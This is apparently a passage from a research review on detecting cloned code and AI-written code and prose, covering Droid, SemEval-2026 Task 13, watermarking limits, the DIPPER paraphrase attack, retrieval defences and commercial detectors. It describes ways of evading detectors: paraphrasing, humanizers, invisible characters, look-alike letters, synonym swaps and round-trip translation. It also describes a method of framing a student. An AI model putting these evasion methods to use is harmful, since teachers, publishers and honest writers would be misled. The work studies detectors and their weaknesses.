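Running the code gives more direct evidence of what it does. *HyClone* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether pairs of Python programs did the same thing. When a model classified a pair as different, HyClone ran both programs on test inputs the model had written, and counted the pair as clones if at least 80% of the outputs matched. Running the programs raised recall from 6% to 81% for GPT-4o-mini and from 58% to 85% for DeepSeek-V3. False positives also increased. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of non-clone pairs wrongly accepted as clones rose from about 1% to 17%.

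One input that produces different outputs is enough to prove that two programs differ, but *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tests can't prove two programs are the same, because the programs may differ on an input nobody tried. This is a serious limit in security work, where a flaw may appear only on rare inputs. A malicious program may also do nothing harmful during a test, and a reviewer needs a safe place to run it.

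Formal analysis aims to cover all inputs at once. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, for much the same reason that Cohen's perfect virus detector can't exist, so practical tools check narrower properties. They may trace which data can reach a sensitive operation and pass the result to a classifier. *LLMxCPG* gives this kind of information to a language model, and its F1 score on one collection of programs rose by 2.1% after the programs were rewritten.

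Giving a classifier a program's data flow doesn't guarantee that the classifier will rely on it. On Xu and colleagues' rewritten contest programs, FA-AST, which uses data and control flow, still had an AUROC of 0.75, while most of the other trained detectors fell to around chance. But GraphCodeBERT, which also uses data flow, fell to 0.37, which means it tended to score clone pairs below unrelated pairs.

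## Detectors of AI-written code

Several groups want to know whether a person or a model wrote a program, which running the program cannot show. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) mentions teachers who mark programming assignments, employers who set coding tests, and researchers who need to be sure that people wrote the code they are studying. Project maintainers may want to review model-written contributions more closely because they can contain security flaws. People who build training datasets worry that models will get worse if trained on other models' output.

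Teachers, dataset builders and maintainers need different things from a detector. A teacher who might accuse a student needs a very low false positive rate. A dataset builder with plenty of code can mistakenly discard a fifth of the human-written files and lose little, but has to catch nearly all the machine-written ones. A maintainer may not need a detector at all, since a security flaw matters whoever wrote it.

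### Why code is harder than prose

A programmer often has fewer words to choose from at each point than an essay writer does. The language's syntax dictates the brackets and keywords, the library the names of its functions, and in a short exercise the task much of the rest. The remaining choices are mostly names, comments, layout and how to divide up the code.

Ordinary programming tools change several of the features that detectors of AI-written code rely on. A formatter converts indentation, spacing and line breaks to a fixed standard, often every time the programmer saves the file. A refactoring tool can rename a variable throughout a project or move lines into a new function. Using a formatter is good practice, so it is weaker evidence of concealment than running a student essay through a rewriting tool.

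Many detectors built for prose measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, but code is fairly predictable whether a person or a model writes it. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose AI detectors performed near chance on code.

### The Droid collection

Droid, released in July 2025, consists of a dataset and a family of detectors trained on it. The dataset has 1.06 million samples in seven languages (C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python), with output from 43 models. It covers general-purpose software, solutions to programming contests, and research code. Each sample belongs to one of four classes:

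- Human code.
- Machine code.
- Mixed code, which a person started and a model continued, filled in or rewrote.
- Disguised code, which a model wrote so as to look human. About half came from models that the researchers had asked to write like a person, and half from models trained to prefer human answers over machine ones.

The detector, DroidDetect, is built on ModernBERT, a general-purpose language model for analysing text. Orel and colleagues trained it to sort samples into the classes, then added two refinements. The first trains the model to represent samples of the same class similarly and samples of different classes differently. The second addresses possible mislabeling, since some of the "human" code was published after coding assistants became popular. The researchers removed the 7% of human samples about which an earlier detector was least certain. This may have removed some machine-written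 code, but it could also have removed code by honest programmers with unusual styles, whose work is most likely to be wrongly flagged. Together, the refinements raised the larger detector's F1 on the four classes from 92.7% to 94.3%.

The larger detector averaged 99.2% across languages at separating human from machine code, even without the refinements, and scored 93.2% on research code. Variety in the training data mattered a great deal. A smaller version trained only on general-purpose software scored 99.3% on such code but 53.7% on contest solutions. One trained only on Java scored 96.4% on C#, which has similar syntax, but 75.6% on Python.

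The table shows how detectors performed on disguised code. "Retrained" means the researchers trained an existing detector further on Droid's data. The DroidDetect figures are from before the refinements.

| Detector | Human code wrongly flagged | Disguised code caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 47% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 16% | 48% |
| M4 | 60% | 73% |
| M4, retrained | 9% | 67% |
| CoDet-M4 | 62% | 63% |
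| CoDet-M4, retrained | 4% | 51% |
| DroidDetect, small | 7% | 92% |
| DroidDetect, large | 2% | 92% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged human code almost five times as often as disguised machine code. CoDet-M4 flagged 63% of the disguised machine code, but it flagged human code just as often, so its flags were almost no help in telling the two apart.

Orel and colleagues attribute DroidDetect's 92% to the disguised samples in its training data, and say a modest number is enough. That is plausible, but the table can't establish it, because the detectors are also built on different models. The disguised test samples came from the same collection as the training samples, so DroidDetect might do much worse against a new kind of disguise, as the hardened Android detectors did.

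### Detecting layout

In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) detected AI-written code accurately with much simpler methods. They measured properties of each program, such as average line length and number of loops, and trained standard classifiers on the measurements. The best reached an AUROC of 0.995 and an F1 of 97.1%, and performed about as well as a classifier built on CodeBERT, a language model for code. The most informative measurements were the average numbers of spaces and tabs at the start of a line, the share of blank lines, and how deeply the code was nested.

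A formatter changes the first three. Nirob and colleagues didn't test reformatted code, so the size of the loss is unknown, but part of the signal would probably survive. The number of leading spaces depends on both indent width and nesting depth, and a formatter standardises the width without changing the nesting. If models produce tidy, regular layout and the detector has learned to associate it with them, a student who formats code they wrote themselves also becomes more likely to be flagged.

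There is some evidence that detection can work with fewer layout cues. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, converted tabs to spaces, trimmed the ends of lines and collapsed long runs of blank lines before training. Their detector still came sixth of 81 in a competition, though its score was only 0.737.

Comments are no more dependable than layout, since anyone can delete them. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tried about 30 measurements and kept two, the share of lines that are comments and the share of verbs in those comments, because models tend to explain their code in comments. Chauhan and Nur give a counterexample in which their detector classified GPT-4 code with wordy comments as human and a terse human function as machine-written.

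Some clues are accidents of copying. Yotkova and colleagues noticed that about 5,000 of 500,000 training samples had the name of the programming language alone on a line, apparently left over from the formatting that chatbots put around code. Flagging those samples as AI-written and labeling the rest human improved their score by 0.05 over labeling everything human. Anyone can remove this clue by deleting the line before submitting the code.

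### The SemEval-2026 competition

SemEval, an annual series of shared tests for language technology, included a competition on detecting machine-written code in 2026. *SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81 teams entered the main subtask, separating human from machine code. The training set had 500,000 samples, more than 90% of them Python and the rest C++ and Java, all solving algorithmic problems. The test set added five languages, as well as research and production code.

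Teams did almost perfectly on code like the training data and much worse on the test. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a large language model trained for the task. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues used CodeBERT in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026). Yotkova and colleagues tried GraphCodeBERT, a related model, before settling on their simpler system, and tested it on a sample of 1,000 programs.

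| System | F1 on familiar code | F1 on test code |
|---|---|---|
| *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, official entry | 0.989 | 0.730 |
| *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, larger model | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Subhiksha G and colleagues | 0.994 | 0.353 |
| Yotkova and colleagues, GraphCodeBERT | 0.982 | 0.251 |

*Whitespaces Don't Lie* trained on 500,000 samples and tested on 100,000, the same sizes as the competition's training and validation sets, so its 0.995 score probably also came from code similar to its training data.

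Ispas and Nisioi give code length as an example of a cue that fails to carry over between programming languages. Across the training data, machine-written code averaged 1,053 characters and human-written code 600, but in C++ and Java the human-written code was longer. A detector that learned from Python to treat long code as machine-written would be wrong more often than right in those two languages.

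Badly placed thresholds caused much of the damage. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that with the usual threshold of 0.5, their model had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for human and machine code) of 0.480, slightly below random guessing. When they flagged code only if the model was 100% confident, macro F1 rose to 0.698, enough for tenth place in the competition. The model's confidence scores contained useful information, but far too many of them were high on unfamiliar code.

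Subhiksha G and colleagues' detector had the same problem. It caught 88% of the machine code, but only 22% of its flags were right.

### New languages, new domains and new models

Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, examined the same weakness in a larger benchmark, with two million samples from 77 models in nine languages. They again trained detectors on algorithmic code in three languages, then varied the language and the domain separately. Averaged over detectors, macro F1 was:

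| | Familiar language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| New domain | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Detectors' performance fell far more on code from a new domain than on code in a new programming language. If a university buys a detector tested on contest problems, it will probably perform worse on research code, even if everything is in Python.

On the whole test, every trained detector scored below random guessing, which got 45.7%. Always choosing the more common class scored 43.8%, which implies that this class made up about 78% of the test. Six of the nine simplest classifiers scored 18.0%, almost exactly what they would get by giving every program the rarer label. That label was probably "machine", because the programs that every detector got wrong were all human ones flagged as machine-written. So these six classifiers seem to have flagged everything, as one might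 expect when a threshold set on familiar code is applied to very different code, and their low scores may not mean that they had learned nothing. If the competition's test had a similar mix, Subhiksha G and colleagues' flags were right about as often as flags assigned at random.

Orel and colleagues also asked two general language models to classify a 5% sample without any training for the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason first, scored 62.3%, better than any trained detector. Newer models may do better, but a teacher would need a much higher score.

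Identifying which family of models wrote a program is even harder. The average score was 0.149 for models that had appeared in training and 0.046 for new models from the same families. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues, who came fifth in the competition's version of this task, report in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) that comments and other natural language in the code were valuable clues.

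Orel and colleagues cite better results from CodeMirage, an earlier benchmark on which trained detectors scored above 80% on both code from unseen models and paraphrased code. They take this as a sign that CodeMirage is too easy. It might also mean that detectors handle a new model or a reworded program better than a new kind of software.

### Why watermarks work poorly in code

A model's developer could add a watermark so that a detector doesn't have to guess from style. Typically, the developer makes the model favour a secret half of the possible next tokens (words or symbols), and the detector counts how many tokens come from that half. This works only where the model has more than one suitable token to choose from.

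Entropy, which Unit 42 measured for characters in scripts, can also measure how much choice there is at each token. If eight continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one has a probability of 98% and another 2%, it is about 0.14 bits. Many tokens in prose have high entropy, while code has long runs of low-entropy tokens, such as the closing bracket after a function's arguments. Replacing these with unlikely tokens would often break the program, so a usable watermark has to leave them unchanged.

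In an invented example, the model has a real choice at 150 tokens of a 200-token passage in prose, but at only 40 in code. At each of these free tokens, the watermark makes the model pick from the favoured half 90% of the time. The other tokens fall in that half 50% of the time by chance. The detector flags passages with at least 117 favoured tokens, for a false positive rate of about 1%.

Watermarked prose averages 160 favoured tokens, and the detector catches nearly all of it. Watermarked code averages 116, so the detector misses about half. An editor could then change half of the free tokens, choosing replacements without regard to the watermark.

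| Passage | Caught before editing | Caught after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | almost 100% | 99% |
| Code | 47% | 11% |
| Code, counting only free tokens | almost 100% | 58% |

A proportion of edits that barely affects the watermark in prose destroys it in code, where detection has much less margin. Ignoring the forced tokens helps a lot, as the last row shows (with the threshold reset to 28 of 40). But the detector then has to run a language model over the code to identify which tokens were free, and edits to the file may change the result.

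How much of the watermark signal is lost in practice depends on the program and the watermark. Renaming is likely to be especially damaging, since names are among the few parts of code that can be chosen freely, and a refactoring tool can change every occurrence of a name at once. In many schemes, the favoured half of the vocabulary also depends on the preceding token, so each changed name disrupts detection at the next token too. Longer files give the detector more evidence, so a watermark might survive in a large project even if it would be useless on a homework exercise.

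### When most files are mixed

Models now write most new code at the leading AI laboratories, while people direct and correct them. In 2025, Orel and colleagues already considered purely machine-written code rare in practice, so Droid has a mixed class.

For the mixed class, a model continued or filled in programs after the researchers kept between 10% and 85% of the human lines. A program that is nine-tenths machine-written therefore gets the same label as one that is mostly human-written. Every mixed sample also starts with human code. The dataset has no class for machine code that a person then edited, as when a developer corrects an AI agent's work or a student disguises a chatbot's answer.

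Detectors often misclassify mixed code, which is partly human and partly machine-written. Skurla and colleagues came fifth of 32 teams in the competition's four-class subtask, with a score of 0.686, but their system did worst on the mixed class, which it mainly confused with machine code. On AICD Bench, the best detector labelled only 39% of mixed samples correctly and called 58% fully machine-written. Most of its errors were on new data, especially human programs that a Llama model had rewritten. It's not obvious that "machine" is the wrong label for these programs, since the model produced the final text. The person supplied the design, which a detector that judges style can't pick up.

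Orel and colleagues' figures imply that, if the same detector only had to decide whether a model was involved at all, it would miss about 3% of machine code, 2% of mixed code and 7% of disguised code. It would also flag 23% of purely human code, which makes it too unreliable for accusing students.

The detector could still be useful where most files involve AI. Suppose 900 of 1,000 files involve a model, and the detector catches 97% of those and flags 23% of the human ones. It flags 896 files, of which 97% involve a model, hardly more than the 90% among all files. But of the 104 files it doesn't flag, 77 are human. A dataset builder who keeps only the unflagged files raises the share of human code from 10% to 74%, but loses 23 human files. The detector is then more useful for finding human code than machine code, provided its error rates hold on the builder's files, which the competition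 results give good reason to doubt.

The others often used authorship as a stand-in for something they could check more directly. A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands a program can ask the student to explain or change it. A company that needs to know which lines came from a model can have its coding tools record this as they write. Recording wouldn't work for an employer's take-home test, because the applicant controls the computer and would have to supply the record.

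## The DIPPER paraphrasing experiment and its later re-tests

Prose leaves a writer many more choices than code does, which gives a detector more evidence but also gives a paraphraser more to change without altering the meaning. In 2023 a paraphraser called DIPPER seemed to show that attackers could beat detectors, and researchers have used it to test detectors ever since. Newer detectors are much better at recognising text it has paraphrased, though the size of the improvement depends on the measure used.

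### How open detectors read text

Many open detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so it can also rate text that someone else wrote. The usual summary of these ratings is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N words. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. AI text usually has low perplexity, because a model writes by choosing words that it considers likely. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, had a small GPT-2 model rate answers to the same questions. The median perplexity was 44 for people's answers and 11 for ChatGPT's.

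Perplexity alone is a crude guide, since people also write predictable sentences. DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself:

score = log p(x) − average of log p(x′),

where x is the text and each x′ is a copy with a few words changed. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely and the score is high. Changes to human text have a less consistent effect. Fast-DetectGPT computes much the same quantity in one pass through the model, and Binoculars compares the ratings of two models.

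Other detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of human and AI text. RADAR is one of these, and its developers trained it adversarially against a paraphraser.

Paraphrasing is most obviously a threat to the detectors that measure predictability, because it replaces the very words they rate.

### The 2023 experiment

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes DIPPER, a paraphraser trained on English translations of foreign novels. Two translations of the same paragraph are paraphrases of each other, so the researchers paired them to make 6.3 million training examples. Most earlier paraphrasers worked on one sentence at a time, but DIPPER could use the surrounding text to reword and reorder several sentences together, and its user could choose how much to change.

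The researchers had three language models continue passages from Wikipedia, then paraphrased each continuation once. They set every detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate. On text from GPT-2 XL, the strongest paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. The commercial detector GPTZero also caught less. Watermark detection held up best, but its rate still fell from 100% to 57.2%.

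The 70.3% figure overstates how well DetectGPT worked on newer models, because it was measured on text from GPT-2 XL, which was already old and small. Even before paraphrasing, DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of the text from a larger model, OPT-13B, and none of the text from GPT-3.5, the kind of model people were starting to use. DetectGPT works best when it can use the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and outsiders didn't have those for GPT-3.5.

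Krishna and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrases kept their meaning. By an automatic measure, 94% of the GPT-2 XL paraphrases made at the strongest setting were closer to their originals than the average pair of published translations of the same text are to each other. That standard is fairly lenient, since literary translations can differ a good deal, but human raters in the study also found that DIPPER preserved meaning well.

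### Matching text against stored outputs

The same paper proposed a defence that ignores predictability altogether. The company that runs a language model stores everything the model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, the company searches its store for the closest match:

score(y) = the highest similarity between y and any stored output.

If the score passes a threshold, the company reports that its model wrote the text. A paraphrase keeps most of the content, so it should still resemble its source.

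Krishna and colleagues tested this with stores of 15 million AI-written passages. At a 1% false positive rate, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages modelled on Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% of those modelled on Wikipedia. The best search method was BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by the words they share with a query. It beat a method that compared overall meaning, probably because a paraphrase keeps names and other distinctive words.

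Larger stores contain more accidental matches, so the detection threshold has to rise. Going from 1 million to 15 million passages lowered the detection rate by one percentage point on the books and by 9.6 points, to 80.4%, on Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in 2023 at about 2 billion visits a month, which is more than 130 times the size of their largest store. If every fifteenfold increase lowered the rate by another 9.6 points, the search would catch about 63% of Wikipedia-style paraphrases in a store of one month's outputs. This is a crude extrapolation, and better search methods exist, but the rate would probably fall below 80.4% at that scale. The storage would be cheap, at an estimated 5 terabytes a month.

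The search also does badly on short passages. It caught fewer than 25% of paraphrases when the query was about 20 words long, and needed queries of around 50 words to work well.

Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the search. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran passages through DIPPER up to five times. The search caught almost everything after one round, but its accuracy fell below 60% after five. The passages also lost some meaning. Human raters gave 70% of first-round paraphrases one of the top two marks for preserving content, compared with 61% of fifth-round ones.

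The scheme needs every major provider to cooperate, because each company can recognise only its own model's outputs. Even then, it misses text from open models that people run on their own computers, because no provider records those outputs. It can also mistake human writing for AI output, because models sometimes reproduce famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, which then enter the store.

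Privacy is a harder problem because even a yes-or-no answer from a search service reveals something about what other people have asked a model to write. Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting the service to trusted users such as teachers and limiting the number of searches, which would also stop students from testing drafts against it. A user might still ask the company to delete a conversation under European data protection law before handing in the essay. Krishna and colleagues think detection could justify refusing such requests, but a court might disagree.

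Sadasivan and colleagues describe a way to frame someone for using AI. A teacher gives a student's genuine essay to the model and asks for a paraphrase. The company that runs the model stores the paraphrase, so the student's essay now matches an AI output. This worked every time in their experiment. Checking dates would help, because an output stored after the student submitted the essay can't be its source.

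### A ceiling on what a detector can do

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection must become harder as AI text becomes more like human text. Their argument uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how different two sources of text are:

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|.

The sum runs over all possible texts. M(x) is the probability that the AI produces the text x, and H(x) is the probability that a person does. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

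TV is also the widest gap between TPR and FPR that any detector can achieve. Suppose 70% of AI texts and 20% of human texts are formulaic, and the two sources differ in no other way. Then TV is 0.5, and a detector achieves the widest gap by flagging every formulaic text, which gives a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%.

It follows that TPR can never exceed FPR + TV. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, so this limit on the curve also limits the area:

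AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV = 0.5, the AUROC ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. At an FPR of 1%, the same TV limits the TPR to 51%. Catching 90% of AI texts at that FPR would require a TV of at least 0.89. Even the best possible detector may not reach the AUROC ceiling; in the formulaic example, it reaches only 0.75.

The theorem is sound, but the pessimistic forecast holds only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues offer some evidence that it does, mainly that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text than smaller ones did. But GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, so a better version imitates its training data more closely. Chat models are also trained to be helpful, which seems to make their writing more distinctive.

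Later measurements fit this explanation. In tests by Shill and Nandi, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on text from ChatGPT but 0.430, worse than guessing, on text from MPT, an older model without chat training. Each figure probably comes from only a few dozen texts, and the way the models chose their words also differed. Still, more capable models haven't automatically produced text closer to human text. But an attacker can train a model specifically to imitate people, and the theorem applies fully to that case.

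Krishna and colleagues object that the bound doesn't apply to searching stored outputs. They are right that their search uses information that isn't in the text, so it can recognise even a perfect imitation of human writing. But the search fails once enough rewriting has removed the text's resemblance to the stored copy.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read many of its posts. For n independent posts, the total variation distance is roughly

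TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nI),

where I is a positive number that depends on how different the two sources are. However small the original difference, TVₙ approaches 1 as n grows, and the ceiling on AUROC rises with it.

The formulaic example shows how quickly this can happen. The detector now counts an account's formulaic posts and flags the account if it has enough of them.

| Posts examined | Formulaic posts needed for a flag | AI accounts flagged | Human accounts flagged |
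|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 20 | 9 | 99.5% | 1% |

Smaller differences take much more text to detect. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so a TV of 0.1 requires about 25 times as many as a TV of 0.5. Related samples, such as sentences on one topic, also give the detector less information than independent ones.

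In one set of experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Existing detectors also did better on longer passages. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with length.

Chakraborty and colleagues have a good answer for bot accounts, but a weaker one for student essays. A teacher may have only one essay, or several of which only one was written by a model. The calculation also treats a person's posts as random draws from all human writing, but people have consistent styles. Suppose the 20% of human posts that are formulaic all come from the same 20% of people. Twenty posts by one of these people would all be formulaic, so the detector would wrongly flag that person with more confidence than it would after one post. The false positive rate would stay at 20% however many posts it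 checked.

Detectors are less reliable on short texts, even without an attacker. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's TPR at a 1% FPR fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR appeared to improve, from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts.

### The same paraphraser in 2026

Shill and Nandi repeated the DIPPER attack in October 2026, by which time detectors had improved. They tested nine detectors on a sample from RAID, a large public collection of human and AI texts with altered versions of each. The sample covered eight kinds of writing and eleven AI models.

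As noted earlier, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, while all nine caught less AI text at a fixed threshold. Some invented scores can reproduce both of Binoculars' results. Suppose human texts score evenly between 0 and 10, so that a threshold of 9.9 flags 1% of them. Before paraphrasing, 74% of AI texts score 12 and the other 26% score 4.4. The detector catches 74%. Texts at 12 outscore every human text and texts at 4.4 outscore 44% of them, so

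AUROC = 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.44 ≈ 0.854.

Paraphrasing then pulls a few of the high scores below the threshold and raises the low ones, leaving 68% of AI texts at 12 and 32% at 8. The detector now catches only 68%, but

AUROC = 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.80 ≈ 0.936.

The texts at 8 now outrank most human writing without reaching the threshold.

The low scores rise because DIPPER leaves traces of its own, which help Binoculars recognise AI text that it had trouble recognising before the paraphrase.

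Binoculars' drop from 74% to 68% is small, though given the margin of error, the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 points. Older methods did much worse, with a plain likelihood score going from catching 21% of AI texts to 6%. This suggests that better detectors explain part of the change since 2023, although the AI texts also differ between the two experiments.

The drop across all nine detectors didn't recur on a second collection, DetectRL, where DIPPER raised the TPR of five detectors, including Binoculars, which went from 73% to 78%. Translating the text into another language and back was far more damaging there, and cut Binoculars' TPR to 9%. Some kinds of rewriting can therefore still evade detectors, even though DIPPER has become less effective.

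### Altering human text as well

Most tests of this kind compare altered AI text with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi altered both in the same way, which they call a two-sided test. The table gives their DIPPER results on RAID. Both TPR columns use a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human text.

| Detector | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, AI text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | TPR before | TPR after |
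|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% |
| Plain likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% |

The apparent gains disappear when both human and AI texts are paraphrased, because paraphrasing also makes human writing look more like AI writing. At the same threshold, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Across both collections and all types of alteration, AUROC rose in 39 of 162 combinations when only the AI text was altered, as is usual. There was no statistically significant gain when both were altered.

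Invisible characters caused the worst false flags. On DetectRL, two detectors flagged all 1,440 human texts that contained them. A better underlying model made Fast-DetectGPT more accurate on ordinary text but more vulnerable. With that model, it flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts on RAID, compared with 2% with the weaker model.

These figures are a worst case because few honest writers fill their essays with invisible characters, but many do ask a language model to polish a draft. On DetectRL, polishing raised the share of human texts flagged from about 1% to between 5% and 14%, depending on the detector. In the earlier example of a university with 9,000 human-written essays, polishing every essay this way would raise the number of false flags from 90 to 1,260 at the 14% rate.

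### What input cleaning can undo

Defenders can reverse some alterations before scoring a text, much as antivirus scanners stripped useless instructions out of viruses. Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, and collapsed repeated spaces.

Removing invisible characters restored 97% of the affected texts exactly and returned every detector to its original performance. Replacing look-alike letters brought detection on RAID back to between 86% and 104% of its original level, and removing extra spaces brought it back to between 90% and 100%.

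Shill and Nandi also tried cleaning texts with a much longer list of look-alike letters. This changed 15% of unaltered RAID texts, compared with 3% for the short list. The longer list increased false flags on ordinary human writing for four of the nine detectors, while the short list did so for none.

Cleaning can't reverse word substitutions, because the new words are as legitimate as the old ones. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. AI text consists largely of likely words, so nearly every replacement makes it less predictable. The trained classifiers lost less, with RADAR falling from 24% to 16%, but they caught so little to begin with that their robustness was of limited use.

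Shill and Nandi also tried a defence in which the detector paraphrases every text before scoring it, since an attacker can't choose the wording of that paraphrase. But paraphrasing removed much of the evidence that separated human from AI writing. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on texts that nobody had tried to disguise.

### Heavier and repeated rewriting

In March 2026, Baidya and colleagues used a small language model to rewrite two collections of answers to questions, both lightly and heavily, and tested five trained classifiers on each collection. Light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of the ten cases. Baidya and colleagues write that it never lowered AUROC, but their own results include one fall, from 0.990 to 0.951. Heavy rewriting, which added a second, more aggressive pass, lowered AUROC in eight of the ten cases compared with the originals.

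Light rewriting probably added more traces of a model than it removed, as DIPPER did for Binoculars. Heavy rewriting hurt detection more, but every classifier still picked up some signal. The best classifier on the first collection, a RoBERTa-based model, fell from 0.990 to 0.962, and the most fragile one fell from 0.990 to 0.857.

These figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a classroom, because the researchers left the human text unaltered and counted an AI text as detected if its score passed 0.5, with no limit on false positives. One classifier still detected 92% of heavily rewritten AI texts in the second collection, but it labeled almost everything as AI, giving even human texts an average score of 0.85.

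PADBen, a 2025 benchmark by Zha, Min and Sushmita, focuses on repeated paraphrasing. Shill and Nandi cite it as finding that detectors fail on text paraphrased this way. Sadasivan and colleagues found the same for detection that searches stored outputs. Shill and Nandi applied DIPPER only once, so their encouraging results may not hold for repeated paraphrasing.

Shill and Nandi also note that paraphrasers built for evasion still work. One trained against detectors reduced the average true positive rate to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate. Krishna and colleagues also built DIPPER to evade detectors, but they trained it only on pairs of paraphrases, without any detector's scores. Shill and Nandi call this kind of paraphrasing incidental and conclude that it no longer works reliably.

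### Human text that a model has reworded

PADBen also separates AI rewordings of AI text from AI rewordings of human text, which other benchmarks often combine. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, July 2026) measured the difference between the two, using 1,800 human texts from news, fiction and the web. For each text, four open language models produced a new text on the same topic, a rewording of that new text, and a rewording of the human original. None of the instructions mentioned detectors.

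The table shows the share of each kind of text that the detectors flagged, at a threshold that flags 1% of the original human texts.

| Detector | AI text | AI text, reworded by the same model | Human text, reworded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

A model produced the final wording in all three columns, yet the detectors missed most of the reworded human texts. One possible reason is that the model has to keep the writer's facts, names and order of ideas, which may be less predictable than what it would generate on its own.

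The models changed the human texts more than the AI texts, so the comparison doesn't establish that human origin caused the difference. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average edit was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for AI texts. Perrone and Romano acknowledge this limitation. Separating the two explanations would require rewording both kinds of text equally heavily. The AI models were also fairly small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might give different results.

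Whether flagging 15.1% of reworded human texts is a bad result depends on what the detector is for. Perrone and Romano count these texts as ones the detector should catch, so Binoculars missed 85% of them. Shill and Nandi count them as human, so when Binoculars flagged a similar share in their test, they recorded 14% false accusations. Both rates are too high for a university that allows students to polish their own drafts, which would want a figure close to zero, and too low for one that bans all AI assistance, which would want a figure close to 100%.

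## Commercial detectors against humanizers and imitated style

Researchers tested DIPPER mostly against open detectors, which anyone can download. Universities and publishers often buy commercial detectors instead, whose makers can keep retraining them on text from new models and on rewritten text. Companies also sell humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written.

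In most independent tests, the leading commercial detectors make few mistakes on ordinary human and AI writing, but their results on humanized text vary widely from test to test.

### Error rates on ordinary text

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés and reviews. Four language models wrote matching passages of about the same length. The researchers scored all the passages with three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older open classifier built on RoBERTa.

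With every threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero flagged 0.7% and the open classifier flagged 95%. Depending on which model had written the text, Pangram missed 1% to 3% of the AI passages, GPTZero missed 0.3% to 3% and Originality.ai missed 3% to 37%. Originality.ai's AUROC never fell below 0.98, which means it ranked AI passages above human ones almost perfectly. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more AI passages while falsely flagging a few more human ones.

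A detector with no false flags in 1,992 passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.15% on similar writing, at 95% confidence. Short passages were harder to classify. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, the false positive rate reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news items generated by one model, but the published rates imply there were only nine.

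### Setting the false positive rate first

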